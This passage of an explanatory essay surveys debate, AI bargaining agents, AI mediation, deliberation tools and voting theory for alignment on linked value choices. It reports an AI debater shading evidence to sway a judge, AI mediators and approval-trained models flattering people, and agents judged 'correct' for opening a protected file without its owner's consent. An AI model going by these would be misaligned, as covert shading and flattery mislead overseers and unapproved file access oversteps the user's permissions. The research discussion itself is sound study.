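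This result concerns what the record reveals, and Holland and colleagues did not test whether selective evidence changes a human judge's mind. If it does, the effect would matter more for linked choices than for isolated ones, because the side issue may be the judge's next decision. For example, a debater could win an honest argument for the hospital's ward using evidence chosen to make the clinic look wasteful.

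They propose a partial remedy that lets Bob challenge a steady lean over many rounds as well as a single bad report. An honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The guarantee covers the smallest shading, which previously carried no penalty for Alice, only if the check spans more than 256 rounds, and longer checks mean more work for the judge. The remedy also relies on comparing Alice's reports with probabilities drawn from human judgment, and no such probability exists when a debater favours one museum by describing its needs first and at greater length.

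## Bargaining by AI agents on behalf of people

If the museums bargain, no judge has to decide how much each museum's loss matters, because each can compare what it would gain with what it would give up and refuse a bad deal. The Gallery's curators already know that getting the Renoir would make them want the Cézanne less. In a debate, someone would have to convince a judge of this.

Bargainers can also trade across issues. The Metropolitan might give up two pictures it likes for one that completes a room, a swap that could look foolish to a judge who considered each painting separately. As Fuller argued about the farmers' trade, the parties also don't have to justify the result on general grounds. This is a large advantage on value questions, where two parties may never agree on a principle but may still find terms they both prefer to no deal.

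### Where Fuller thought contract would work

Fuller's basic condition for a contract is that each side values what it gets more than what it gives. Warner explains that the two farmers meet this condition because the last potato in a large crop is worth less to its owner than the first onion. Fuller set aside ordinary sales at the market price, since supply and demand set the price and no other term is important. He was interested in agreements in which the parties make rules for their future dealings. He never listed the rules of fair bargaining, but they would at least have to exclude coercion.

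In *Human Interaction and the Law* (1969), Fuller placed relationships on a scale from intimacy to hostility and argued that contract works badly at both ends. Negotiating terms can disturb the harmony of a family, and no agreement could provide for every change, such as somebody falling ill, a child falling behind at school or the father having to travel. Enemies do not trust each other enough to make a contract or carry it out. Negotiating also forces each side to reveal something about what it wants, which is dangerous if the talks collapse.

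Contract works best in the middle of the scale, among what Fuller called "friendly strangers". They can be open with each other because they have no settled roles to keep up. The two museums fit this description fairly well. Warner says Fuller also thought contract could not order relations between superiors and inferiors, but explains Fuller's reasons only for families and enemies. A likely reason is that a subordinate who cannot refuse has little to bargain with.

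AI agents might ease one of these limits, because they could renegotiate the household chores every time somebody fell ill, with almost no time or effort from the family. But they would not make it any less awkward for a married couple to have a negotiated agreement with each other.

### Searching for a good package

Willing parties can still miss the best deal, because each extra yes-or-no issue doubles the number of packages. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, shorten the search by mapping which issues affect one another. In a utility graph, each issue is a point, and a line joins two issues if the value of one depends on the other. When the links run only between pairs, a party's value for a package is

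Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the package includes item *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *aᵢ* is the value of the item alone, and *aᵢⱼ* is the adjustment for having both *i* and *j*. Suppose the Gallery values the Renoir at 7 and the Cézanne at 6, with an adjustment of −4 for owning both. The pair is then worth 7 + 6 − 4 = 9. Links among three or more items add further terms.

The software searches for a Pareto-efficient outcome, one where no party can do better without making another worse off. Robu and Klein let the parties pay each other as part of the deal, so the software can search for the outcome with the highest combined value and the parties can divide the gain through payments.

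One of Robu and Klein's examples has eight issues: four in one cluster, three in another, and one that connects the two. A full search would check 2⁸ = 256 packages. The software instead sets the connecting issue to "yes" and finds the best answers in each cluster separately, which takes 16 + 8 = 24 checks. It then does the same for "no" and compares the two totals, for 48 checks in all. In a larger example, with 100 issues, five clusters of 20 and six connecting issues, the number of checks falls from about 1.27 × 10³⁰ to about 336 million. They report exponential reductions for many kinds of graph and believe that their method handles the largest linked negotiations so far.

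The software tries every combination within a cluster, so it would not get stuck on the hospital's clinic as an opponent who changed one answer at a time would. But it saves work only if it can find clusters with few connections between them. If the hospital had 100 possible projects and one budget, the budget would link every project to every other, and there might be no separate clusters. The requirement of equal shares links the Timken paintings in the same way. The method should therefore help most with choices that are only partly polycentric.

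The software must also learn what each side wants, by asking how much a package is worth to them or which of two packages they prefer. Friendly museums might answer candidly, but enemies would face the danger of disclosure that Fuller described unless both sides trusted a neutral program with their answers.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether AI agents could trade real belongings for people without supervision. The company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025 its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's Claude agent then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting them.

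Anthropic ran four markets in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only one market was real, meaning that people later met and exchanged the goods. Its agents, all using Opus, made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

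Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are noticeable given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

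People with weaker agents mostly did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result.

This is a problem for using bargaining as oversight, because consent protects principals only if they can recognize a bad deal. Losses are probably harder to spot in an agreement with dozens of linked terms than in the sale of a bike. The evidence comes from a small pilot among volunteers who worked together and had little at stake. They were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

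Project Deal did not test linked choices, since agents mostly traded one item at a time for money. But one agent made a mistake relevant to such choices when, with only a short interview to go on, it bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. A second snowboard is usually worth much less to someone who has one. The parties' knowledge of how their own concerns fit together is a large part of the case for contract, and it can get lost when they delegate.

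### Bargaining among three parties

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the possible gain from trade different bargainers achieved in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has their own private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar a chip. Each player proposes three trades, and either of the others can accept. The researchers compared the results with the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off.

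In one study, 216 people played a bargaining game with coloured chips. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a set of Bayesian agents played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that revised their estimates of the other players' values after every acceptance or refusal. With three colours of chip, people captured 59% of the possible gain and the language models reached 62%. The Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80%, depending on the version of the game.

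They reached those totals in different ways. The Bayesian agents made selfish offers that the others often refused. People's offers were closer to ordinary ideas of fairness. The language models made cautious offers that gave a good deal away, and other language models usually accepted them. A principal might care about that generosity even if the group's total was high. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also didn't mix the three kinds of player, so it did not test whether a Bayesian agent would exploit a generous language model. The game is also much easier than dividing the paintings, because the value of a set of chips is just the sum of their individual values.

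Qian and colleagues also describe an experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote the instructions for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where instructions about bargaining style made little difference.

People may also treat an agent worse because it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) analysed 2,234 participants in a three-player game. In each of ten rounds, the players had 12 points to divide, and any two could settle the division. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", though people made every decision. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round than those labelled "Human" (£0.725 against £0.879).

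Players with the AI label joined 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the others, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. An exploratory analysis found a gap even when all three players agreed. The gap was £0.160 in groups told that the AI acted independently and £0.148 in groups told that it acted for a human, although the data cannot rule out a modest effect of the description. People who send an AI agent to a real negotiation could therefore end up with less. However, the study used one online sample in the United States playing an artificial game, and a real AI agent might bargain well enough to make up the difference.

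### Simulated agreements

Negotiation takes time, and often not everyone affected can take part. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems work out what people would agree to. The proposal is based on contractualism, the view that people with different values can settle what to do by asking what they would agree to under suitable bargaining conditions. An AI system that adopted one group's values would impose them on everyone else. An agreement avoids this if all parties expect to do better under it than under their own best alternative.

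An ideal negotiation would need unlimited time and perfect information, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to approximate it and to use more effort only when the benefit justifies it. Virtual bargaining, in which the system models what each person wants and simulates the deal they would reach, takes more effort than following an established rule but less than bringing the affected people together. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m., but if every affected neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, a system that takes the rule's purpose into account would allow an exception.

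In their formal version, the system chooses the method *m* that maximises

E[∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

Here *xₘ* is the arrangement the method produces, *Δuᵢ* is person *i*'s gain from it and *C* is the cost of using the method. The first term is the product from Nash's bargaining rule, averaged over the system's uncertainty. Nash's rule gives the same result whatever units are used to measure each person's satisfaction, but subtracting a cost removes this advantage. If one person's satisfaction is measured in units half as large, the product doubles but the cost stays the same, so the system may switch to a different method. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to state the problem.

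They tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it is out of reach. In the hard half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. Models told to follow rules wrote little and often got these cases wrong. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but wrote the most. Asking a model to choose its method first gave results in between. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they treated virtual bargaining as the way to find them. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can get models to reason this way, but not that the file's owner would have agreed.

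The farmers' trade needs a general defence unless they actually agreed to it. In a simulation, nobody has agreed to anything, so the claim that the farmers would agree is a prediction that needs evidence. Debaters could usefully argue about whether that prediction is right.

### Unequal power and absent people

The main objection to bargaining is that it rewards whatever power the parties already have. In the hospital example, group 2 could hold on to the clinic simply because the board had approved it before the talks began. Atiyah argues against Fuller that contract presupposes some distribution of entitlements, since people can trade only what they already have. He adds that consumers often lack the money or capacity to enforce their contracts.

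Some contract scholars reply that fairness is already part of contract. *The Five Justices of Contract Law* (Rakoff, 2016) identifies five principles of justice in contract law, including equal exchange. *Precontractual Justice* (Dagan and Dorfman, 2022) bases its account of just contractual relationships on self-determination and substantive equality. But if a deal has to satisfy such principles, someone must judge whether it does, and the parties may still have to defend it on general grounds.

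Giving everyone an equally capable agent would remove the advantage that Opus users had over Haiku users. It might also reduce the penalty for using an AI. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, groups in which every player had the AI label averaged £0.768 per round, only slightly less than the £0.805 in all-Human groups. But a client who can walk away will still get better terms than one who can't, even if their agents are equally good.

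Minimum terms offer more direct protection. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) built software that steers its proposed divisions to give each party at least its outside option, meaning what it would have without a deal. Every proposal in their tests met this condition. Because such a floor still allows very unequal divisions, they also steer the software towards Nash's solution. It reached 99% of the ideal on artificial data, but only 89% and 54% on two collections of human negotiations. They also warn that models trained on human deals copy human failings, such as settling too early.

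A veto also lets each group secure at least its fallback, but it can block good deals as well as bad ones. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), language models represented three groups. In one game, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative requested a plan that would have given them 51, 58 and 60. The first, which got to make the only offer, proposed 77, 33 and 71 instead. The second voted no, so every group got its fallback. The first representative had overlooked a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have left all three groups better off than the fallback and given its own group more than the requested plan.

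With GPT-4.1 in all three roles, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule in games with conflicting interests, each time at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Ali then ran 60 unanimity games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Only six ended in a deal that helped all three groups. The number rose to 31 when the proposer could see how many groups each plan would benefit, which is still no better than choosing at random, since half the plans would have helped everyone. A vote on the threatened group's own request would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games.

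These floors protect only what each party already has, so they do not help a group that has nothing to fall back on. A higher minimum would have to come from a legislature, a manager or some earlier agreement, and whoever set it would need a reason for choosing that level.

People who cannot take part in a negotiation need somebody to bargain for them. Levine and colleagues suggest assigning AI debaters to represent different stakeholders and letting a human committee accept or reject the bargain they reach. One agent could represent the people who will live near the hospital in fifty years. But those people could not correct the agent or refuse its terms, so somebody alive today would have to write its instructions. It is also unclear what these future residents would have without an agreement, because a large decision can change who is born and who moves to the area. Fuller's court had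 a similar problem in setting the price of aluminium, because the price it chose would change who was affected.

The outcome also depends on the number of seats. If two agents represent future people with identical interests, the Nash product counts those people's gain twice, by squaring it, and a third agent would cube it. The bargainers cannot decide the number of seats by bargaining, because they need to know it before they can start.

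## Mediation by AI

Bargaining often goes wrong because the parties have to make the offers themselves. Each museum has to show the other how much it wants the Cézanne, which weakens its position. A party that controls the offer may also ask for too much, as one representative did in Ali's experiment. A mediator, a neutral third party who can propose terms but not impose them, removes some of this difficulty. Each museum could tell the mediator in confidence how much a painting would be worth to it, depending on which others it received, and the mediator could look for a division that suits both.

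An AI mediator could question each side at length for very little money. It could also compare far more packages than a person could, perhaps with search software like Robu and Klein's.

But a mediator who imposes nothing can still decide the result by choosing what to propose. In the hospital example, opening only the ward and opening only the clinic are both better for all three groups than opening neither. Every group therefore has a reason to accept whichever one the mediator proposes, though group 1 gets its favourite if it is the ward and group 2 if it is the clinic. The right to refuse gives no protection, because each group gains either way. The mediator could show the groups both packages, but then they would need some other way to choose between them.

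### Fuller on mediation

In *Mediation—Its Forms and Functions* (1971), Fuller distinguishes a judge, who applies existing norms, from a mediator, who helps the parties create their own. He thought the central quality of mediation was its capacity to give the parties "a new and shared perception of their relationship", which can also help them end it on good terms. According to Warner, Fuller expected a mediator to be impartial, understand what each side wants, and pass on the substance of what each side says without the insults.

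Burns (1989), in *The Appropriateness of Mediation*, describes a dispute that he mediated. A tenant had withheld $200 of her rent to pay for floor covering, and her landlord responded with a notice ending the lease. The rent, the repairs and the payment dates were connected, because the landlord had a mortgage to pay and the tenant had to wait for her salary. Each woman also felt that the other had shown her no respect. The landlord offered a new lease at $400 a month instead of $320, and the tenant had four days to decide. The landlord also dropped the late fees, moved two payment dates and asked for only $80 of the withheld money. Nobody ruled on whether the tenant had been entitled to deduct the cost of the floor.

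Fuller thought mediation needed strong mutual dependence, so that both sides would want to make the effort. His favourite example was an employer and a union. The two museums depend on each other much less, but neither can hang a painting until they agree on a division. Fuller would not have used mediation where clear, impersonal rules work better. If the question is whether a driver went through a red light, a compromise would leave everyone less sure of the rule. Mediation could still help people write or change such rules.

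He also thought mediation worked best with two parties. With three, A might accept the mediator's proposal only if the mediator persuades B to withdraw a concession B has made to C. The mediator would then be working for A against C, and may end up as A's tool or as a fourth participant in the group's maneuvering.

### A dispute with terms to trade

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediation in a dispute between a buyer and a seller. They recruited 164 people online to play the seller, who is accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, always played the buyer. The two sides had to settle the refund, the bad reviews they had posted about each other, and whether anyone would apologise. Each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each one mattered, and could earn a bonus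 for doing well on the important ones.

An AI mediator built on two GPT-5 models joined 55 of the disputes. Untrained people from the same recruitment site mediated another 50, and 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had divided their points.

The potential for a trade depended on how much the two sides' priorities differed. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping the bad review online. Suppose a seller puts 20 points on avoiding the refund and 50 on getting the review removed. If they exchange the refund for the removal, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller gets 50. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, the buyer gets 14 and the seller gets 20. The AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators in combined points grew as the potential for such trades increased, but this trend narrowly missed the usual threshold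 for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The same trend in the sellers' own points was significant (p = 0.04).

The mediators could speak after every message from the buyer or seller. On average, the AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities and the human mediators at 7%. They intervened about equally often (7.1 times per dispute for the AI and 6.2 for the humans), so the difference came mainly from what they wrote. One human mediator told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. In one of its messages, the AI mediator proposed either a full refund, with the buyer returning the jersey and paying for shipping, or a partial refund, with both reviews updated.

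Sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI mediator's messages, but not after the human mediators'. But the AI mediator did not clearly help the parties reach agreement. Talks collapsed in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were novices, and trained ones might have done better.

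The scoring is a more important limitation for linked choices. Hale and Gratch added up the points for each issue, so the refund's value never depended on what happened to the reviews. The experiment therefore tested whether a mediator can find trades between separate issues. A mediator dividing the Timken paintings would also have to learn how the value of each painting depends on which others come with it.

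### More than two parties

The conflict-resolution scholar Menkel-Meadow points out that theories of mediation assume two parties and a third person, and asks what happens to those theories when there are many parties and many complex issues. AI can help with part of this problem, because software can question everyone at once and keep track of what they want. But A's demand in Fuller's example comes from the alliances among the parties, and would arise even if the mediator remembered everything. A mediator, human or AI, could refuse to carry such demands and send every proposal to everyone at the same time, but the parties could still make deals without the mediator's knowledge.

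*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations among several parties over several topics, using six cases from Harvard Law School's training materials. A language model played all the parties. In some runs, an AI mediator looked for misunderstandings, bad feeling and faulty reasoning, and decided when to step in. Another model scored how much the parties agreed.

The mediator helped most when the parties were competitive. Their agreement score rose by 10.65 percentage points with the mediator and by 6.83 without one. When the parties preferred to avoid difficult topics, the score rose by 13.25 points with the mediator and by 17.49 without one. Each figure is an average over 30 simulated conversations. The results suggest that an AI mediator can be useful in a group but should sometimes not intervene. They don't show that it can stay out of alliances, because the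 agreement score could be high even if one party had used the mediator against another.

An AI could also prepare each party separately before the talks. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a negotiation among three roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked for eight to ten minutes with an AI system, and 18 did so with a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI system estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did.

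However, 36.6% of the AI system's messages affirmed what the student said, about twice the human rate. Students who talked to it came to rate the three issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human came to rate them as less important. This suggests that too much affirmation can make people less willing to compromise, which matters when a good package requires everyone to give something up. In a second study with 22 students, new instructions to the AI system cut the rate to 16.8%, but the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant.

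Because the system deals with each roommate alone, it can prepare all three at the same time, but it can't find trades that depend on what the others want. Somebody would have to combine their private reports to find those trades. The students never held the negotiation they had prepared for, so the study does not show whether the coaching led to better agreements.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine works with groups whose members never deal with each other directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in a 2024 *Science* article, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reach mutual understanding through communication.

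The group starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons. One language model uses the opinions to write candidate group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons, and shows the group the leading statements. The members rank these themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system then writes revised candidates and selects among them in the same way. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised winner.

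The predicted vote lets the system test many statements without asking anyone to read them all. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that this simulated election mattered most for producing statements that people endorsed. It also suits linked questions in one respect, because each candidate is a complete statement and nobody has to approve one sentence without knowing what the rest will be. The hospital's patients had to do that when they voted separately on the ward and the clinic.

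The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, a figure that *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) also reports. That lead is modest, and the mediators were people playing the role. But they took several minutes to write a statement, while the AI took seconds. Groups were also less divided after the process.

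Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who include several of the system's developers, note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the original groups had at most five members, a size at which human mediators can still compete. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. They warn that large groups might end up with bland statements, and that it would be hard to check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions reflected what people had written. They mention AI critics and AI debate as possible ways to check this.

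The members never meet, so none can offer the mediator the sort of conditional deal that worried Fuller. The Habermas Machine therefore avoids his problem with three parties, but only by removing the members' dealings with one another. *Beyond Forms, Functions and Limits* (2015) argues that Fuller wrote about mediation to support a wider thesis, that social order grows out of such dealings. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who only exchange text through a machine may not develop the trust they need to carry out an agreement. Even so, participants often reported learning about other people's views, so some of the shared understanding Fuller wanted may not require a meeting.

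### Deliberation by AI representatives

Habermolt, a public website launched in 2026, also spares people most of the writing and ranking. Each user has an AI representative that interviews them and keeps notes. It can then join deliberations while the user is away, write an opinion, propose group statements and rank everyone's proposals. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. Users can correct anything their representative has done.

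*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found that the opinions a language model wrote for users were more alike when the users weren't involved than when they were first interviewed on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 without the user and 0.649 after an interview, although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Having more notes about a user did not make the opinions written for that user more distinctive. The model's habits may therefore have replaced some of what the users thought.

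Corrections could fix this, but only 8 of the 91 users whose representatives ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Low and colleagues also do not know whether taking part changes the users' views. It is hard for people to come to see the others involved differently through a discussion they did not attend.

### The criticism that agreement is the wrong goal

Some critics, several of whom Zaghouani summarises, argue that searching for the most widely endorsed statement is not deliberation. Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not argue for steering deliberation towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of combining rankings all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. A system built to win endorsement may also produce wording that hides a conflict of values instead of resolving it.

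Lawyers had a similar argument about human mediation. Burns discusses the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who thought that courts exist to give force to public values and that settlements prevent them from doing so. In the tenancy dispute, for example, the next tenant with a worn-out floor learned nothing about her rights from the settlement. Fiss also feared that settlement favours the richer party. Burns replies that Fiss compares ideal trials with real settlements, and that the housing court Burns knew seldom came close to the ideal. It would be similarly unfair to compare a perfect AI debate with an imperfect AI mediator.

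Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include an agreed account of where people disagree, which a group can then take into a vote or a negotiation. They also found that the machine gave minority views more than proportional weight after the critiques. So the system need not silence dissent. But its selection rule still favours the statement people are likely to rank highest, and a blunt description of a conflict could lose to a vaguer one.

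Zaghouani proposes changing the rule. The system would choose the statement with the highest value of

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure counts important criticisms that the statement leaves out. Every statement would also have to list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and people would have the final say. Zaghouani proposes this design for others to test. The weights would still determine how much agreement to give up for candour, so participants' representatives and the organisers would have to agree on limits for them beforehand.

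In simulations by Liu and colleagues, agreement scores often fell just after a good intervention, sometimes because the mediator had exposed a hidden disagreement. This is a practical reason not to reward immediate agreement.

### Agreeing on a statement and agreeing on an allocation

Both museums could endorse the statement that each should receive the works that most improve its collection, while each expects to get the Renoir. Neither has to give up particular paintings to endorse that statement, as it would to accept a division. High endorsement of the Habermas Machine's statements is therefore weak evidence that AI can mediate an allocation. Hale and Gratch's experiment was a closer test, because the buyer and seller had to accept or reject definite terms and the seller had money at stake.

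Low and colleagues compared how specific group statements were when produced in ten different ways, using ten Habermolt deliberations. Two language models rated the statements on a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Habermolt's own method scored 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other, while a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

The judges disagreed about how much worse the more specific statement was at representing users' views. Each judge compared each statement with a standard summary and decided which of the two better represented each user's views. According to the first judge, the site's statement won 62% of the clear comparisons and the specific one won 26%. According to the second, they won 93% and 87%. It is not known whether people themselves would accept the more specific statement.

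Even an agreed statement about priorities may not settle an allocation. All three of the hospital's groups might agree that people with long-term illnesses deserve extra weight. But the choice between the ward and the clinic depends on how much extra weight, and the groups might not agree on that.

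## Voting and the aggregation of preferences

A vote could settle the choice between the ward and the clinic even if the voters disagreed about how much extra weight to give people with long-term illnesses. Each voter can apply their own weight, or none, without stating it. Voting also reaches a decision more reliably than bargaining or mediation, because a single unhappy party cannot block the result.

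Fuller's defence of majority rule, which he called negative, does not require anyone to show that the majority is right. On a value question this is an advantage over debate, where the judge needs a reason to prefer one museum's loss to the other's. A vote also counts everyone, including people who argue badly or have nothing to trade. But Fuller did not claim that voting works well for linked choices, and the mathematics of voting gives some reasons to doubt that it does.

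### The case for voting theory in AI alignment

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use it to decide how AI systems behave when people disagree. When developers collect human judgments or write principles for a model, they already have to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Conitzer and colleagues think developers often improvise these choices. A principled method should be fairer, because it takes in more people's views, and more accurate about facts, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. People should also be more willing to accept the result.

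However, someone must choose a voting rule first, and that choice can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. A third rule, ranked pairs, breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B comes first.

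The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, the only rule for ranking them that meets three reasonable demands is a dictatorship, where one person's preferences always prevail. The rule should turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective one. If everyone prefers A to B, so should the group. And the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a workable rule has to give up the last demand, at least in part, and let people's views of a third option affect the choice between A and B.

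### Training on human comparisons as an election

Many developers already run something like an election, though few set out to choose a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at two replies from a language model and say which is better. The developer uses these judgments to fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score, and then trains the language model to write replies that score highly. The usual method assumes that the probability of a person preferring reply *y* to reply *z* is

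σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here *r* is a reply's score, and σ turns any difference in scores into a probability, with equal scores giving one half. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a standard that everyone shares. If people want different things, fitting the scores combines their preferences into a single ranking.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each reply any score, the reward model will rank the replies exactly as a Borda count would. A reply's Borda score here is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, match its actual average. The reward model therefore gives a higher score to a reply that wins more often on average, even if that reply loses an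 important direct contest.

Suppose five people compare three replies to a question about whether eating meat is wrong. Reply A takes a position, reply B sets out both sides and reply C declines to answer. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
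| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others by three to two, so it wins by head-to-head majority. B wins the Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

A would have won if C had not been included, even though nobody thinks C is better than B. This matters because a language model supplies the candidates, and it may write the same reply many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies, though somebody has to decide what counts as a near-copy. They also note that developers often replace the individual judgments on each pair with the majority's verdict before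 fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each reply wins. A would then come first, so a routine step in preparing the data can change the winner.

In practice, training a reward model only approximates a Borda count, because the same parameters produce every reply's score and the scores therefore cannot be set independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one reply above another even when everyone prefers the second. Comparisons also do not record how strongly people feel. A population that is indifferent between two replies can produce the same data as one in which half the people strongly prefer each reply.

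An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that many other machine-learning systems contain voting rules that nobody has examined as voting rules. An explicit vote would at least let people see the rule and argue about it. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes fitting a small reward model to each participant. The AI system writes several complete replies, the personal models rank them, and a published voting rule determines the winner. Freedman tried this on three questions, with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. All four voting rules in the test produced the same winner in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from a single century, but on only one of the three questions when the jury mixed centuries. Freedman wrote the jurors' values by hand, so this is an illustration and not much evidence about real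 people. But it suggests that the choice of rule matters most when people's values differ most and they most need a procedure.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aggregate, because people reward agreement more reliably than correction and a system trained on their approval therefore learns to flatter them. They want AI systems to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful whatever the raters prefer, but would leave room for people's different values within those limits. Choosing between a ward and a clinic seems to fall within those limits, so their objection narrows what people should vote on but still allows a vote on this kind of choice.

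### Linked questions on one ballot

When people vote on several questions separately, the winning combination can be one that nobody voted for. Suppose three voters each support two of three proposals, and each opposes a different one. All three proposals pass by two to one, although nobody voted for all three. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) studied this effect in *The paradox of multiple elections* and found a real case in California.

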